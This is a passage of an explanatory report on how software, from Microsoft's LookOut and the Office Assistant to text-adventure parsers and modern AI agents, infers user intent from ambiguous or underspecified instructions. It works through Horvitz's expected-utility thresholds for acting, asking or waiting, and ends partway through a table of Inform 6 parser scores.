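# How interfaces and games guess what users want, and what this implies for AI agents given ambiguous instructions

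## What a system has to guess when a user gives an instruction

Intent inference is the task of estimating what a user wants from what the user typed, clicked or pressed. The problem is much older than AI assistants. Designers of word processors, adventure games, thermostats and robot arms have had to deal with it because people seldom spell out everything they want, and a joystick or a single button doesn't let them. The problem has recently come up again with AI agents, which are language models that carry out a task over many steps using tools such as a file editor or a browser. An agent usually starts from a sentence or two of instructions.

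### Intent and input

When a user types "clean up this folder," those four words are the input. The intent is what the user wants to bring about. One user might want enough free disk space to install an update, while another might want an accountant to be able to find the March invoices, and a result that pleases one may dismay the other. Input like this is sparse, meaning that it carries too little information to settle the intent by itself, and a single button press on a game controller carries even less.

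An instruction is ambiguous if it has two or more distinct readings. "Clean up these files", for example, can mean deleting files or organizing them. "Sort these files into subfolders" has only one reading, but it is underspecified, which means it leaves out information needed to do the task the way the user wants. The user hasn't said whether to sort by client, year or file type.

Philosophers of language make the same distinction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ambiguity* (2011) gives the example of a speaker with sisters in New York, Kingston and Toronto who announces a visit to "one of my sisters". The phrase has only one meaning, but the listener can't tell from it which city the speaker will visit. In another example, someone orders filet mignon without specifying raw or cooked. A diner would be annoyed to get the meat raw, while a butcher's customer would expect it that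 way. Both the waiter and the butcher can infer the missing detail from the setting, and a waiter who asked about it would seem odd. Much underspecification is harmless in this way, provided that whoever receives the instruction knows what people normally want in that setting.

Ambiguous and underspecified requests can be hard to tell apart in practice. In *LHAW*, a set of deliberately incomplete tasks for AI agents, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) call a request ambiguous when each of its readings could lead to a complete answer, and underspecified when nobody could do the task without the missing facts. They classify "list top customers" as underspecified because the user gives no measure of "top". One could just as easily call it ambiguous, since "top" could mean the customers who spend most or those who order most often.

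### Five responses and three errors

A system that receives an unclear instruction has five courses open to it.

- It can follow the instruction literally, giving the words whatever fixed meaning they have in the program. On a Mac, the menu command Clean Up lines up a folder's icons in a grid and does nothing else.
- It can act on a guess, for example by deleting every file that nobody has opened for a year.
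- It can do a smaller part of the job that is safe under every reading, such as listing the files by size and date without moving any.
- It can ask a clarifying question, which is a question put to the user to learn the intent before acting.
- It can wait. A user who starts dragging invoices into a new subfolder has shown what "clean up" meant.

Some guesses are more visible to the user than others. If the system says it took the request to mean sorting by client, the user can correct it. In a silent guess, the system chooses between readings without telling the user. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), a study of agents that research a question and write up the answer, sorts their replies to unclear queries into three groups: the agent asks, states an assumption and goes ahead, or answers as though the query were complete. Silent guesses fall in the last group.

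The partial response is also an old idea. In 1999, *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, by Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research, advised designers to prefer "doing less" but doing it correctly when the user's goal is uncertain, because the user then gets a useful start and has little to undo. How much there is to undo also depends on the override, meaning any way for the user to stop, reverse or replace what the system did or is doing. If the system deletes the wrong file, restoring it from a recycle bin takes a minute, but once the bin has been emptied, somebody may have lost a signed contract.

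Things can go wrong in three ways. The system may take a wrong action. It may ask a needless question, one whose answer would not have changed what it did. Or it may withhold help, doing nothing or too little for a user who wanted something done. (The Mac's neat grid of icons is help withheld, if the user was short of disk space.)

Reducing one of these errors tends to increase another. Suppose a system receives 100 requests to clean up a folder. In 80 of them, the context makes its best guess 95% likely to be right, but in the other 20 its best guess is only 60% likely to be right. If the system always acts on its best guess, it will do the wrong thing about 12 times, 4 times in the clear cases and 8 in the doubtful ones. If it asks in the doubtful cases, wrong actions fall to 4, but 12 of its 20 questions are needless because it would have guessed right. If it waits in those cases instead,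 wrong actions also fall to 4, but 12 people go without help it could have given. To avoid the last 4 wrong actions, it would have to question all 100 users, including 88 whose requests it would have guessed correctly.

The designer in this example controls only how sure the system must be before it acts. Horvitz showed how to calculate this action threshold, the probability of a right guess above which acting is better than the alternative. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases another. Better evidence can reduce all three kinds of error at once. For example, a system with access to the user's other folders, arranged by client, would have fewer doubtful cases.

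Language models face the same trade-off. Li, Wu and Meng (2026) report in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* that models given underspecified queries often commit to one reading and answer with misplaced confidence. Prompting alone led the models to ask questions on every query, or to ask questions too vague to bring out the missing fact. Pu and colleagues found that, among the leading models they tested, GPT-5.2 asked too much and the Gemini models too little.

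Asking the user a question carries its own risks. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) studied agents that turn plain-language requests into database queries, and required them to ask a set number of questions before submitting an answer. The extra questions recovered a substantial part of the lost performance, but some concerned details that did not matter and others the user could not answer. In software engineering, *Asking What Matters* (2026) found that performance often levelled off or even fell as agents asked more questions, because the replies filled the model's working text with irrelevant material. A needless question can therefore contribute to a wrong action as well as annoy the user. *AgentAbstain* (2026), which tests whether agents hold back when they should, pairs cases that call for holding back with near-identical ones in which the agent ought to act, so that the test does not reward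 caution for its own sake.

### The debate between Shneiderman and Maes

In 1997, Ben Shneiderman and Pattie Maes publicly debated how far, if at all, software should act on guesses. Shneiderman, head of the Human-Computer Interaction Laboratory at the University of Maryland, argued for direct manipulation, a term he had coined in 1982. Maes, of the MIT Media Laboratory, argued for software agents. They debated in January at a conference on intelligent interfaces and again in March at CHI 97, a large annual conference on human–computer interaction.

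In a direct manipulation interface, the user performs each action and sees its result at once, as when dragging a file into a folder. In his position statement in *Intelligent Software Agents vs. User-Controlled Direct Manipulation* (Maes, Shneiderman and Miller, 1997), Shneiderman asked for visible objects that the user points at, and for quick, reversible steps with an immediate effect. He doubted that "user intentions are so easily determined". If people can pick what they want from a display, nobody has to determine their intentions. They can also predict what each action will do, and so accept responsibility for it. Shneiderman pressed this last point hardest. He said that operators of cockpits and nuclear control rooms switch off automatic systems whose behaviour they cannot predict, and that they may lose useful help in an emergency by doing so.

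In the printed transcript of *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997), Shneiderman describes a plot of 4,700 young offenders' cases in which odd lines appeared. His team suspected a bug, but clicking on the lines revealed a batch of drug arrests, all from one county on one day. The viewers had no intention of looking for such a thing until they saw the lines, so before then there was no intent for an agent to infer.

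Maes began by describing the state of computing. People now used computers to reach the World Wide Web, which no one had organised and which changed daily. The new users were ordinary consumers, many of whom could not set the clock on a video recorder. People also had more to keep track of than they had time for. Shneiderman could answer some of these points by promising better displays, but not her comparison with car repair, which shows that control over every step is worth little to someone who does not want to do the task. Maes said that she would not mend her own engine even if the car had a perfect interface for doing so, because she wanted someone else to do it.

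Maes and Shneiderman disagreed less than their billing as opponents suggested. Maes called agents and direct manipulation complementary and insisted that users must be able to bypass the agent. She deliberately chose applications in which errors did little harm, such as suggesting a web page, because she thought it would be very hard to build agents that were always right. Her boldest example, an agent called Kasbah that sold second-hand goods, had little to guess because the owner of a U2 album would tell it to ask $12, accept no less than $9, and hold out for most of two months before lowering the price. When her agents had to infer a person's interests, they mostly made suggestions. Shneiderman conceded "half a point". He welcomed adaptive methods beneath the surface, as in a car engine that adjusts its own fuel mixture, so long as the driver could still predict what the pedal would do.

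Maes attributed much of their remaining disagreement to the different problems they worked on. Shneiderman worked with trained professionals and orderly data, while she worked with occasional users and the Web. That seems right, but it doesn't explain their disagreement about responsibility, on which neither gave way. Shneiderman thought that talk of intelligent agents let people blame the computer. Maes replied that users should be responsible for an agent they had delegated a task to, and that she didn't think this was unique to agents.

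An accident during the debate illustrates the difficulty. Maes had suggested that Shneiderman's autofocus camera was itself a sort of agent. Alan Wexelblat was taking pictures with it while they talked, and most came out blurred. He had assumed that pointing the camera at the stage was enough, but it focused on whatever was in the centre of the frame, which was a poster behind the speakers. The camera guessed from little input, without showing what it had focused on, and nobody noticed the mistake in time to correct it. Shneiderman blamed himself for not explaining the camera, Wexelblat for using it, and perhaps the manufacturer for not providing adequate feedback.

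Neither speaker gave evidence that settled the dispute. The transcript describes no trial of the two approaches on the same task. CHI 97's press release for the event, *Software Agents Hotly Debated at Conference on Computers and Human Factors* (1997), acknowledged that successful agents were still very rare.

### Mixed initiative

In 1999, several researchers proposed combining the two in mixed-initiative systems, where either the user or the software may take the next step. *Mixed-Initiative Interaction*, Hearst's introduction to a set of essays on the idea, describes a strategy in which the person and the computer each contribute what they do best at the most useful moment. Her example was AIDE, a statistics assistant that suggested ways to explore a dataset and also took direction from the analyst.

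Horvitz made the proposal more exact. He attributed some of the trouble with interface agents to poor guesses about users' goals, and some to bad timing and to giving users too few chances to start, stop or correct the automation. In his twelve principles, he therefore treats wrong guesses as normal events that the designer must plan for. The system estimates how likely the user is to want a service, then provides it, asks the user or does nothing. The user can start or dismiss the service directly and can finish by hand whatever it got only partly right. This approach keeps Shneiderman's visible controls and Maes's delegation, but the designer now also has to quantify how bad it is to interrupt someone.

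### Written instructions to AI agents

The CHI 97 press release defined agents as programs that "accept high level instructions and act autonomously over indefinite lengths of time", a description that would also fit today's agents. *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025), a study of people using commercial AI agents, treats them as a revival of the interface agents of the 1990s. There is still no agreed definition. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, defines an agent in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code.

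But a model works within a harness, the software that gives it tools, permissions and a way to reach the user. However uncertain the model is, it can hardly ask the user a question in the middle of a task if the harness doesn't support that.

Someone who tidies forty files by hand makes forty small decisions and sees the result of each. When the user instead types "clean up this folder" to such an agent, the agent has to make all of those decisions. It can take the same five courses of action as any earlier system, but its tools can permanently delete the files.

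Questions are also more disruptive when a user has handed over a long task than they are in conversation. Pu and colleagues point out that they interrupt the user's other work, hold up the task until the user answers, and reduce trust if they come too often. Agents still ask them. When Anthropic used Claude to classify why its coding agent, Claude Code, stopped working, 13% of the stops were to clarify a vague or incomplete request, and another 35% were to offer the user a choice between approaches.

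Agents also respond differently to ambiguous and missing information. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 48 tasks, making the goal, the context or the constraints of each either ambiguous or absent. For all three, leaving information out lowered the agents' success more than making it ambiguous. But ambiguity may be harder for an agent to notice. When Pu and colleagues replaced a detail with a loose phrase such as "the file", agents often made a confident but wrong assumption, whereas deleting the detail could leave a gap obvious enough to prompt a question.

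This report includes the following nine cases because each offers a documented method of guessing or some evidence of what happened when the guess was wrong, and because they range from button presses that a game must respond to in a fraction of a second to written tasks that an agent may work on for hours.

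## How LookOut and the Office Assistant decided when to act, ask or wait

LookOut was an experimental add-on for Microsoft Outlook that offered to add meetings to the user's calendar. It was the central example in Horvitz's 1999 paper on mixed-initiative interfaces. Without LookOut, someone who got an email proposing lunch on Thursday had to open the calendar, find the day, and type in the times and a title. LookOut tried to do all of this from the text of the email. Since the user hadn't asked for anything, it first had to estimate whether they wanted a meeting in the calendar.

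### From an email to an appointment

When the user opened a message, a text classifier processed the header, subject and body and estimated the probability, p, that the user would want to look at the calendar or schedule something. The classifier was a linear support vector machine, a program that learns from labeled examples how much weight to give each feature of a text when sorting texts into two categories. The developers trained it on about 1,000 emails, half of them about scheduling. If the user opened the calendar soon after reading a message, LookOut stored that message as another scheduling example, so the classifier kept learning in use.

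When p was high enough, LookOut searched the text for a date and time. It worked out relative dates from the day the sender wrote the message, so "tomorrow" in yesterday's email meant today, and it had rules for phrases such as "later in the week" and "grab lunch". Then it opened an appointment form with its guesses filled in, and the user could correct them before saving.

When a user clearly wanted to schedule something but the email didn't say when, LookOut opened the calendar at the day, week or month that best fitted the text, often a week view, and left the rest to the user. This followed the preference for "doing less" under uncertainty described in the previous section. Horvitz argued that even a wrong guess would leave the user in roughly the right part of the calendar.

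### When acting is better than waiting

Suppose for now that LookOut can only act or wait. The user either wants to schedule something (G) or does not (¬G), and LookOut either acts (A) or waits (¬A). Each of the four possible outcomes has a utility, which is a number for how good it is for the user. Horvitz put the utilities on a scale from 0 to 1.

- u(A,G) is the utility when the system opens the form and the user wanted it.
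- u(A,¬G) is the utility when the system opens the form and the user did not want it.
- u(¬A,G) is the utility when the system does nothing and the user has to schedule the meeting by hand.
- u(¬A,¬G) is the utility when the system does nothing and the user wanted nothing.

The system can't tell which outcome it will get, so it compares averages, weighting each utility by its probability. These averages are the expected utilities of acting and waiting:

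Act: p × u(A,G) + (1 − p) × u(A,¬G)

Wait: p × u(¬A,G) + (1 − p) × u(¬A,¬G)

At the action threshold, p\*, the two are equal. Setting them equal and solving for p gives

p\* = [u(¬A,¬G) − u(A,¬G)] / ([u(¬A,¬G) − u(A,¬G)] + [u(A,G) − u(¬A,G)])

In the formula, u(¬A,¬G) − u(A,¬G) is the harm a wrong action does compared with leaving the user alone, and u(A,G) − u(¬A,G) is the benefit of a right action compared with leaving the user to do the work. The threshold is the harm divided by the sum of the harm and the benefit. If the two are equal, the system should act whenever it is more than 50% sure. If a wrong action does nine times as much harm as a right one does good, the system should act only when it is more than 90% sure.

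In a made-up example, a wanted form has a utility of 1 and an unwanted one 0. Doing nothing has a utility of 0.4 if the user wanted the meeting scheduled and 0.8 if not. The harm of an unwanted form is then 0.8 and the benefit of a wanted one is 0.6, so p\* is 0.8/1.4, or about 0.57.

The threshold also depends on the situation, so two emails with the same p can call for different responses. It is higher when the user is deep in other work, because an unwanted window does more harm then. It is lower on a large screen, where the window covers less of what the user is looking at, and when the user is in a hurry and loses more if the system fails to help.

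### Asking as a third option

LookOut could also ask. A question slightly delays a user who has a meeting to schedule and annoys one who doesn't, though usually less than an unwanted form would. In the running example, suppose asking has a utility of 0.85 if the user has the goal and 0.6 if not. The expected utilities at three values of p are as follows.

| Probability p | Wait | Ask | Act | Best choice |
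|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.10 | Wait |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.50 | Ask |
| 0.9 | 0.44 | 0.83 | 0.90 | Act |

There are now two thresholds. Waiting and asking are equally good when 0.8 − 0.4p = 0.6 + 0.25p, which gives a p of about 0.31. Asking and acting are equally good when 0.6 + 0.25p = p, which gives 0.80. LookOut would wait below 0.31, ask between 0.31 and 0.80, and act above 0.80.

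Suppose a wrong action were much harder to undo, for instance because the program also sent a reply accepting the invitation. Give that outcome a utility of −3, which is outside the paper's scale but doesn't affect the method. The system should then act only above a probability of 0.96, and ask in some cases where it would previously have acted. It should still start asking at 0.31, because the utilities of waiting and asking haven't changed.

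Suppose a question is worth only 0.6 to a busy user who wants the meeting scheduled and 0.3 to one who does not. Asking then beats waiting only when p is above 0.71 and beats acting only when p is below 0.43, so it is never the best choice. The system again acts above the single threshold of 0.57 and waits below it. At a p of 0.6, it would therefore ask a user with time to spare but act without asking when the user is busy. To avoid this, a designer who lowers the value of questions for busy users would also need to lower the value of unwanted actions. If the value of the unwanted form fell from 0 to −0.5, the threshold would rise to 0.68.

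### The value of a question

The figures of 0.85 and 0.6 for asking combine how useful the answer is with how much the question bothers the user. Decision theorists separate the two by calculating the value of information, which is how much having the answer would improve the expected outcome.

At a p of 0.5, the best choice without asking is to wait, which is worth 0.6. If the system knew the answer, it would act for the half of users who want the form, worth 1, and leave the other half alone, worth 0.8. That averages 0.9, so the answer is worth 0.3. Being asked lowers the value by 0.15 for a user who has the goal (from 1 to 0.85) and by 0.2 for a user who does not (from 0.8 to 0.6), or by 0.175 on average. Asking is therefore better than waiting by 0.125. At a p of 0.9, the answer is worth only 0.08, because the system would nearly always do the right thing without asking, and the question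 lowers the value by about twice that.

The method extends to questions with any number of answers. For each possible answer, the system finds the best action it could take after hearing it and the value of that action. It averages these values, weighted by each answer's probability, then subtracts the value of its best action without asking and a penalty for asking. The result is the question's net value. If no answer would change what the system does, the information is worth nothing and the question is needless, as defined in the previous section. If there are several possible questions, the system should ask the one with the highest net value.

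Horvitz and Tim Paek, a colleague at Microsoft Research, used decisions of this kind in DeepListener, a program that took spoken commands. *Models of Attention in Computing and Communication*, by Horvitz, Kadie and colleagues, describes three uncertainties the program had to handle at once: whether the speaker was addressing it or someone else in the room, what the speaker had said, and what the speaker wanted. It compared the utilities of different replies with the stakes of carrying out the command. In one example, it first gave only a subtle sign that it might have heard something meant for it, then asked for clarification after another utterance before acting.

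A program that uses speech can also mishear the answer to its question. Suppose it mistakes one yes in five for a no, and one no in five for a yes. If p is 0.5, the value of the answer in the running example falls from 0.3 to 0.16. That is less than the 0.175 lost by asking, so the program should not ask.

### The cost of interruption

Even a correct guess can be badly timed. If LookOut had opened the calendar as soon as a message appeared, the user would have had to get the window out of the way to finish reading. The developers therefore recorded how long several users spent on a message before opening the calendar themselves. These pauses lasted seconds and followed an S-shaped curve as messages got longer, rising slowly for short messages, faster for medium-length ones, and levelling off for long ones.

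LookOut waited for the time given by this curve before offering help. It could also fit a curve to one user's habits, using only the occasions when that user had started the scheduling. Alternatively, the user could set a fixed delay. Horvitz expected pauses to depend also on how confusing the dates in a message were, and was still studying this in 1999.

His group later built a system called the Notification Platform around the cost of interruption. It decided whether to pass on emails, instant messages, news and stock prices. The system estimated how much more valuable it was for the user to learn something now than whenever they would have looked anyway, then subtracted the cost of the disruption, in dollars. A message that a meeting will now start within ten minutes is valuable immediately but worthless by lunchtime, whereas a newsletter is about as useful later.

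The program estimated how disruptive an alert would be by using evidence from the user's calendar, keyboard, microphone and camera to assign a probability to each of about 15 states of attention, such as "high-focus solo activity". In one example, only two instant messages were worth more than the disruption they would cause. Bounded deferral was a compromise between interrupting and staying silent, in which a device would look for a good moment to deliver a message but always deliver it before a deadline.

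### Horvitz's twelve principles

Calculating when to act is only one of the twelve principles in Horvitz's 1999 paper. His advice to designers, in condensed form, is to do the following.

1. Automate only where this gives users real value over doing the task by hand.
2. Allow for uncertainty about the user's goals.
3. Time services according to the user's attention.
4. Weigh costs, benefits and uncertainties before acting.
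5. Ask the user about important doubts, but count the cost of bothering people needlessly.
6. Let the user start or stop the service directly.
7. Keep wrong guesses cheap.
8. Offer a less precise service when the system is less sure.
9. Let the user complete or refine the result.
10. Give the system the manners people expect of a helpful assistant.
11. Keep a memory of recent interactions so that the user can refer back to them.
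12. Go on learning from what the user does.

LookOut put most of these principles into practice. If LookOut did not detect that the user wanted to schedule something, the user could start it by clicking its icon at the edge of the screen. Users could also leave it in manual mode, where it acted only when asked but could put a red check mark on the icon when it would otherwise have acted. In another mode, an animated character asked its questions aloud and recognised spoken replies such as "yeah", "nah" and "go away". If nobody answered, the character made an apologetic gesture and disappeared. How long it stayed depended on p, and it stayed longer if the user said "hmmm". Horvitz compares this to the behaviour of a courteous butler. The eleventh principle is the least evident in LookOut, as the paper describes no feature that let a user refer back to an earlier exchange.

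### Lumière

By 1999 Microsoft had sold an assistant that broke several of these principles. It grew out of Lumière, a research project that began in 1993 and tried to infer from Excel users' actions what help they needed. The prototype had to choose among about 40 kinds of problem, whereas LookOut later had to recognise only one goal.

*The Lumière Project* (Horvitz, Breese and colleagues, 1998) first tested whether people could work out what a user was trying to do by watching the user's screen. Volunteers were given a set of spreadsheet tasks and told that an experimental help system would follow their work and sometimes offer advice. The advice came from Excel experts in another room, who could see the volunteer's screen but did not know the tasks. Researchers call this a Wizard of Oz study. The experts could identify the volunteers' goals, but it was hard, and they were unsure most of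 the time. Some goals became clear only after a period of confusion.

The volunteers knew that the system was experimental, but they took the experts' bad advice seriously and often began trying out whatever feature it mentioned. The expert then concluded that the guess had been right and sent more advice along the same lines, so both of them could spend some time on the wrong problem. With practice, the experts offered less advice, broke it into small steps, and started it with phrases like "if you are trying to do x". Any system that learns by watching its users can make the same mistake, because what users do next may be a result of the system's own guess.

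The team built a Bayesian network to automate the experts' work. The network modelled how likely various causes were to produce various signs. For example, a person who would welcome help is more likely to pause after a burst of activity, or to search through one menu after another. Other signs included undoing a command and closing a dialog box without using it. Because people also pause for other reasons, such as a ringing telephone, the program used the signs it observed to calculate a probability for each possible cause. Older actions counted for less, with their weight halving after a certain number of further actions. If the user typed a question, the program combined these probabilities with evidence from the words, of which it recognised about 600.

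From all this, Lumière calculated a probability for each kind of help and, separately, the probability that the user wanted help at that moment. When the second probability passed a threshold set by the user, a small window opened with suggestions. According to Horvitz's web page *Lumiere Project*, the window did not take over the keyboard, and it had a slider from "bother me less" to "bother me more" that moved the threshold. If the user ignored the window, it showed a short apology and then disappeared. Lumière offered nothing further until its estimate of the most likely problems had changed.

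### From Lumière to the paperclip

The Office Assistant, released with Office 97 in January 1997, was a cartoon character in a small window. Users could pick from several characters, but most saw the default, a paperclip named Clippit that soon became known as Clippy. The Assistant's models were shallower than the prototype's but covered far more goals, up to thousands in each Office program.

Horvitz and colleagues list what the product lacked. It kept no record of the user's skills, and it considered only a few simple, recent actions instead of patterns over time. When the user typed a question, it ignored what the user had just been doing. It also did not calculate whether to offer help, and its statistical model ran only when the user asked for assistance. In an interview with Salon (1997), Horvitz played down the Assistant's intelligence, and the article explained that the Assistant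 used keywords to guess what a question was about.

The paperclip appeared uninvited because the Office team had added a simple set of rules that made it pop up with tips, not because of the statistical model. Horvitz writes that the researchers worried when they heard of this plan, because they expected it to distract people.

The Assistant's most notorious rule applied when somebody opened a new Word document, typed "Dear" and a name, and pressed Return. The Assistant then said that the user seemed to be writing a letter and offered to help. Steven Sinofsky, who worked on Office at the time, calls this rule "really the mistake" in Hardcore Software's *042. Clippy, The F\*cking Clown*. The team had thought it harmless because Word already displayed a tip about its letter-writing feature at that point. Anyone who accepted the offer got a complicated series of forms, and most of the options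 went unused.

The rule's guess was probably right nearly every time, since people who type "Dear Susan" at the top of an empty page are writing letters. But the rule didn't account for whether they wanted help, and most adults know how to write a letter. The Lumière team had distinguished a user's goal, meaning the task they are working on, from a need, meaning information or automation that would make the task easier. The threshold for acting applies to the chance of meeting a need, which may be only 5% even when the system is 99% sure of the goal.

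Horvitz and Sinofsky disagree about how much of the failure the research Office left out would have prevented. Sinofsky recalls with some pain that the researcher behind the Bayesian methods later told *The Economist* that Office had not used enough of them. He thinks the methods were inadequate at the time because Office had too many commands and too many points at which to decide whether to step in. Lumière's human experts also had difficulty, which gives his view some support. However, the mistake Sinofsky considers the worst was a fixed rule, and letting users set the threshold with a "bother me less" slider directly addresses an offer that comes too often. Neither man cites a trial of Lumière's version in everyday use, so their disagreement remains unresolved.

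### Why users disliked the Assistant

Luke Swartz's Stanford senior thesis, *Why People Hate the Paperclip*, drew on theory, interviews with Word users and an experiment with different on-screen agents. According to The Harvard Crimson's *What Not to Do With a Paper Clip*, he blamed both the basic idea and its execution. He thought an agent should leave users feeling in control and follow human etiquette, and that Clippy did neither. He considered the unprompted offer of help with letters its main fault. He also found that people's reactions depended on what they thought the agent was, whether it looked like a character and whether it told jokes. Some users found Clippy helpful or entertaining.

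*About why people hate Clippy* (Nova, 2009) quotes two further findings from the thesis. Beginners, the Assistant's main intended users, were not sure what it was supposed to do. More experienced users blamed it for things it had nothing to do with, such as Word's automatic formatting. Swartz suggested that they were so used to software doing only what they told it that they attributed any independent action to the character on the screen. Some of the anger at Clippy was therefore about other features, and the complaints are a poor measure of how well the Assistant guessed.

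Clifford Nass was a Stanford professor whose research on how people treat computers socially had influenced the Assistant's design. In *How I Made Clippy Lovable*, he points out that the Assistant kept offering help with letters however often the user refused. He thought fixing this would require advanced artificial intelligence. That seems too pessimistic, because a program could do it by storing two numbers, a count of acceptances and a count of refusals. If both counts start at one, the estimated chance of acceptance is 1 in 2 at first, 1 in 3 after one refusal and 1 in 4 after two. With the utilities of the running example, asking is worthwhile only above 0.31, so the program would stop offering after the second refusal. Lumière had also held back an offer that the user ignored.

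In 1998 Microsoft asked Nass to show that Clippy could be improved. He did not change how it guessed what users wanted, but made the character ask whether its help had been useful. If the user said no, it pretended to be angry and opened an email to Microsoft complaining about the help system. Nass showed this version to 25 computer users and reports that all of them loved it. He gives no measure of whether they got more done, so his account mainly shows that people can like an assistant even if its guesses are no better. Microsoft was impressed but did not adopt the idea.

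Clippy is still a byword for misplaced help. *Intelligent Failures* (Baym, Shifman and colleagues, 2019) examined 1,148 examples of Clippy memes and concluded that much of the humour comes from Clippy's failure at "knowing its limits".

Users could turn the Assistant off from the beginning. Sinofsky says the team made the "very difficult decision" to allow this after technically minded people reacted badly to early versions and many wanted to switch it off at once. The next release of Office kept an improved Assistant. In April 2001, Microsoft announced that the Assistant would be off by default in Office XP, saying the new version was so easy to use that nobody needed Clippy any more (Microsoft, 2001). The Assistant was last included in Office 2003 on Windows and Office 2004 on the Mac (Encyc, *Office Assistant*). In Microsoft's *More about learning from the past*, a post written while the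 company was developing the next version, Sinofsky wrote that almost all reviewers had disliked the Assistant but that people still sent letters saying how much they loved it.

### Where the numbers come from

How well the expected-utility approach works depends on the numbers the designer chooses. Users could change LookOut's default utilities or set the two thresholds directly. Horvitz observes that setting the thresholds still implies a judgement about utilities. For example, a user who sets the action threshold at 0.9 is treating a wrong action as nine times as harmful as a right one is helpful.

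Few people could give such a ratio if asked, but they notice when they are annoyed, and Lumière's slider let them respond on the spot. The slider will probably drift towards "bother me less", because users see every unwanted offer but never learn about help the system could have given and did not. Hui and Boutilier, in *Who's Asking For Help?*, treat each person's preferences about interaction as another uncertainty for the software to estimate. Users then don't have to supply numbers, but the system must infer their utilities from the same sparse input it uses to infer their goal.

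The probability p also needs checking. LookOut's initial training set was half relevant messages and half irrelevant ones, and real inboxes are unlikely to have that balance. Suppose that only one email in ten concerns scheduling. If the program assumed an even split, a message it rated at 0.80 would actually have a probability of about 0.31. In the running example, the program would be close to acting when it should be near the borderline between asking and waiting. Continued learning from the user's own mail could have corrected such an error over time. The paper gives no figures for how accurate the probabilities were, and does not mention adjusting them for how common scheduling messages are.

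The 1999 paper also didn't show that LookOut left its users better off. Horvitz argues that it saved them steps, which is plausible, since a correct guess replaced a lot of clicking and typing. But the only user data he reports are the pauses used to build the timing model. He doesn't compare people who used LookOut with people who didn't, or report how often it interrupted people unnecessarily. He had demonstrated LookOut in a national television commercial in 1998, before any such comparison existed.

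The history of the Office Assistant suggests that a short trial might not have settled the matter anyway. Microsoft spent more than 25,000 hours on usability studies for Office 97, and Sinofsky remembers the tests of the Assistant as the most intensive the team had ever done on a single feature, with people flying to Japan and Europe to repeat them. The character often surprised the volunteers, and they praised it more than most people would now believe. But a volunteer in a laboratory would see the offer of help with a letter only once or twice, while a secretary who typed ten letters a day would have seen it about fifty times in the first week and would probably have stopped reading it well before the week ended.

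## How text adventures choose between readings of a typed command

A text adventure, also called interactive fiction, describes a place in words and waits for the player to type a command such as GET LAMP. The program then updates its simulated world and describes the result. The part of the program that turns the typed line into an action is called the parser. Because the player has typed a command, the program only has to work out what it means, whereas LookOut and the Office Assistant had to guess whether the user wanted help at all.

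### From a typed line to an action

In Inform, a widely used language for writing text adventures, a game's author lists the patterns that a command can follow, such as "shoot [something] at [something]". The parser looks for a pattern that fits the player's command and tries to fill each blank with an object, usually one that the player's character can see or reach. If this works, the game checks whether the action is possible, for example whether the gun is loaded. If no pattern fits, the player gets an error message.

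Text adventures have "perhaps the least friendly user interface of all time", according to *NAIL* (2019), a paper about a program that plays them. For the paper, researchers collected 20,263 commands from written solutions to 188 games. Most were short, and four-word commands such as "unlock chest with key" were uncommon. Most also used a small set of verbs for moving around, picking things up and examining them. The nouns varied much more from game to game, so someone who has played one text adventure knows most of the verbs for the next but has to find out what its objects are called.

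### Two Eiffel Towers

Pattern matching alone can't settle which object a player means when two objects fit the same command. *Does the player mean*, a page in the Inform 7 manual, gives the example of a scene that contains both the real Eiffel Tower and a souvenir model of it. If the player types GET TOWER, the parser asks, "Which do you mean, the great Eiffel Tower or the souvenir model Eiffel Tower?" The question is needless because nobody expects to pick up the real tower.

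To prevent it, the author can add the rule "Does the player mean taking the great Eiffel Tower: it is very unlikely." Such rules grade a reading as very likely, likely, possible, unlikely or very unlikely, and any reading without a rule counts as possible. The model tower now ranks higher, so the parser chooses it and prints "(the souvenir model Eiffel Tower)", followed by "Taken."

A rule can also depend on the situation. In another of the manual's examples, a player is very unlikely to mean a cursed dagger, but likely to mean it if the character is hypnotised. The five grades rank the readings without giving them probabilities, and the parser does not calculate how bad a wrong choice would be, so it has nothing like LookOut's action threshold. An author who wants the game to be more careful with dangerous objects has to write that into the rules.

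The grades matter only if the command is ambiguous. A player who types GET GREAT EIFFEL TOWER will try to take the real tower, however implausible that is. If the rules leave several readings equally plausible, the parser still asks which one the player means, and it lists all the candidates, not just the best ones. If the scene also contained a chocolate tower, the question would list the chocolate tower, the souvenir and the real tower.

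Some rules fail because the parser identifies nouns one at a time. Suppose a game contains a can of shoe polish, a shoe polish vending machine and a tree, and the author adds a rule that throwing the can at the tree is likely. When the player types THROW POLISH AT TREE, the parser has to choose a meaning for "polish" before it has identified the tree. The rule applies only to the can and the tree together, so it has no effect. For a few actions, such as putting one thing in another, the parser identifies the second noun first. A rule can therefore make OAK in PUT COIN IN OAK mean an oak chest rather than an oak tree.

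### Stating the choice before acting

The parser prints the name of the model tower in brackets, so the player can see how it read the command without having to answer a needless question. According to Inform 7's *Clarifying the parser's choice of something*, the line appears only when the choice matters, so the game does not announce which of three identical gold coins it picked. The game's author can reword the line, for example to "(The little one, obviously.)" The line covers only the first noun in a command, so if the second could mean an oak chest or an oak tree, the game would not announce that it had chosen the chest, although the description of the result might make this clear.

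The player can't react to the bracketed line in time to stop the action, because the result appears straight after it. The line mainly shows the player that something has gone wrong. Inform games have a built-in command for undoing a turn, which makes most wrong guesses easy to reverse. Coding agents that state an assumption and carry on, which a later section covers, also rely on the user being able to undo the changes.

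### The scores in Inform 6

The older Inform 6 chooses between objects by scoring each one. Inform's *Helping the parser out of trouble* gives the full rules. After discarding objects that the player cannot have meant, the parser awards points as follows.

| What the parser checks | Points |
|---|---|
| The author's hint, from 0 to 9 | 1,000 × the hint |
| The object suits the verb, e.g. the player is holding it and the verb calls for a held object | 500 |
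| The object is not concealed | 100 |
| Where the object is | 60 or 40 if the player has it or it is in the room, 20 elsewhere, 0 for compass directions |
| The object is not scenery | 10 |
| The object is not the player's own character | 5 |
| The object matches a pronoun the player typed | 1 |

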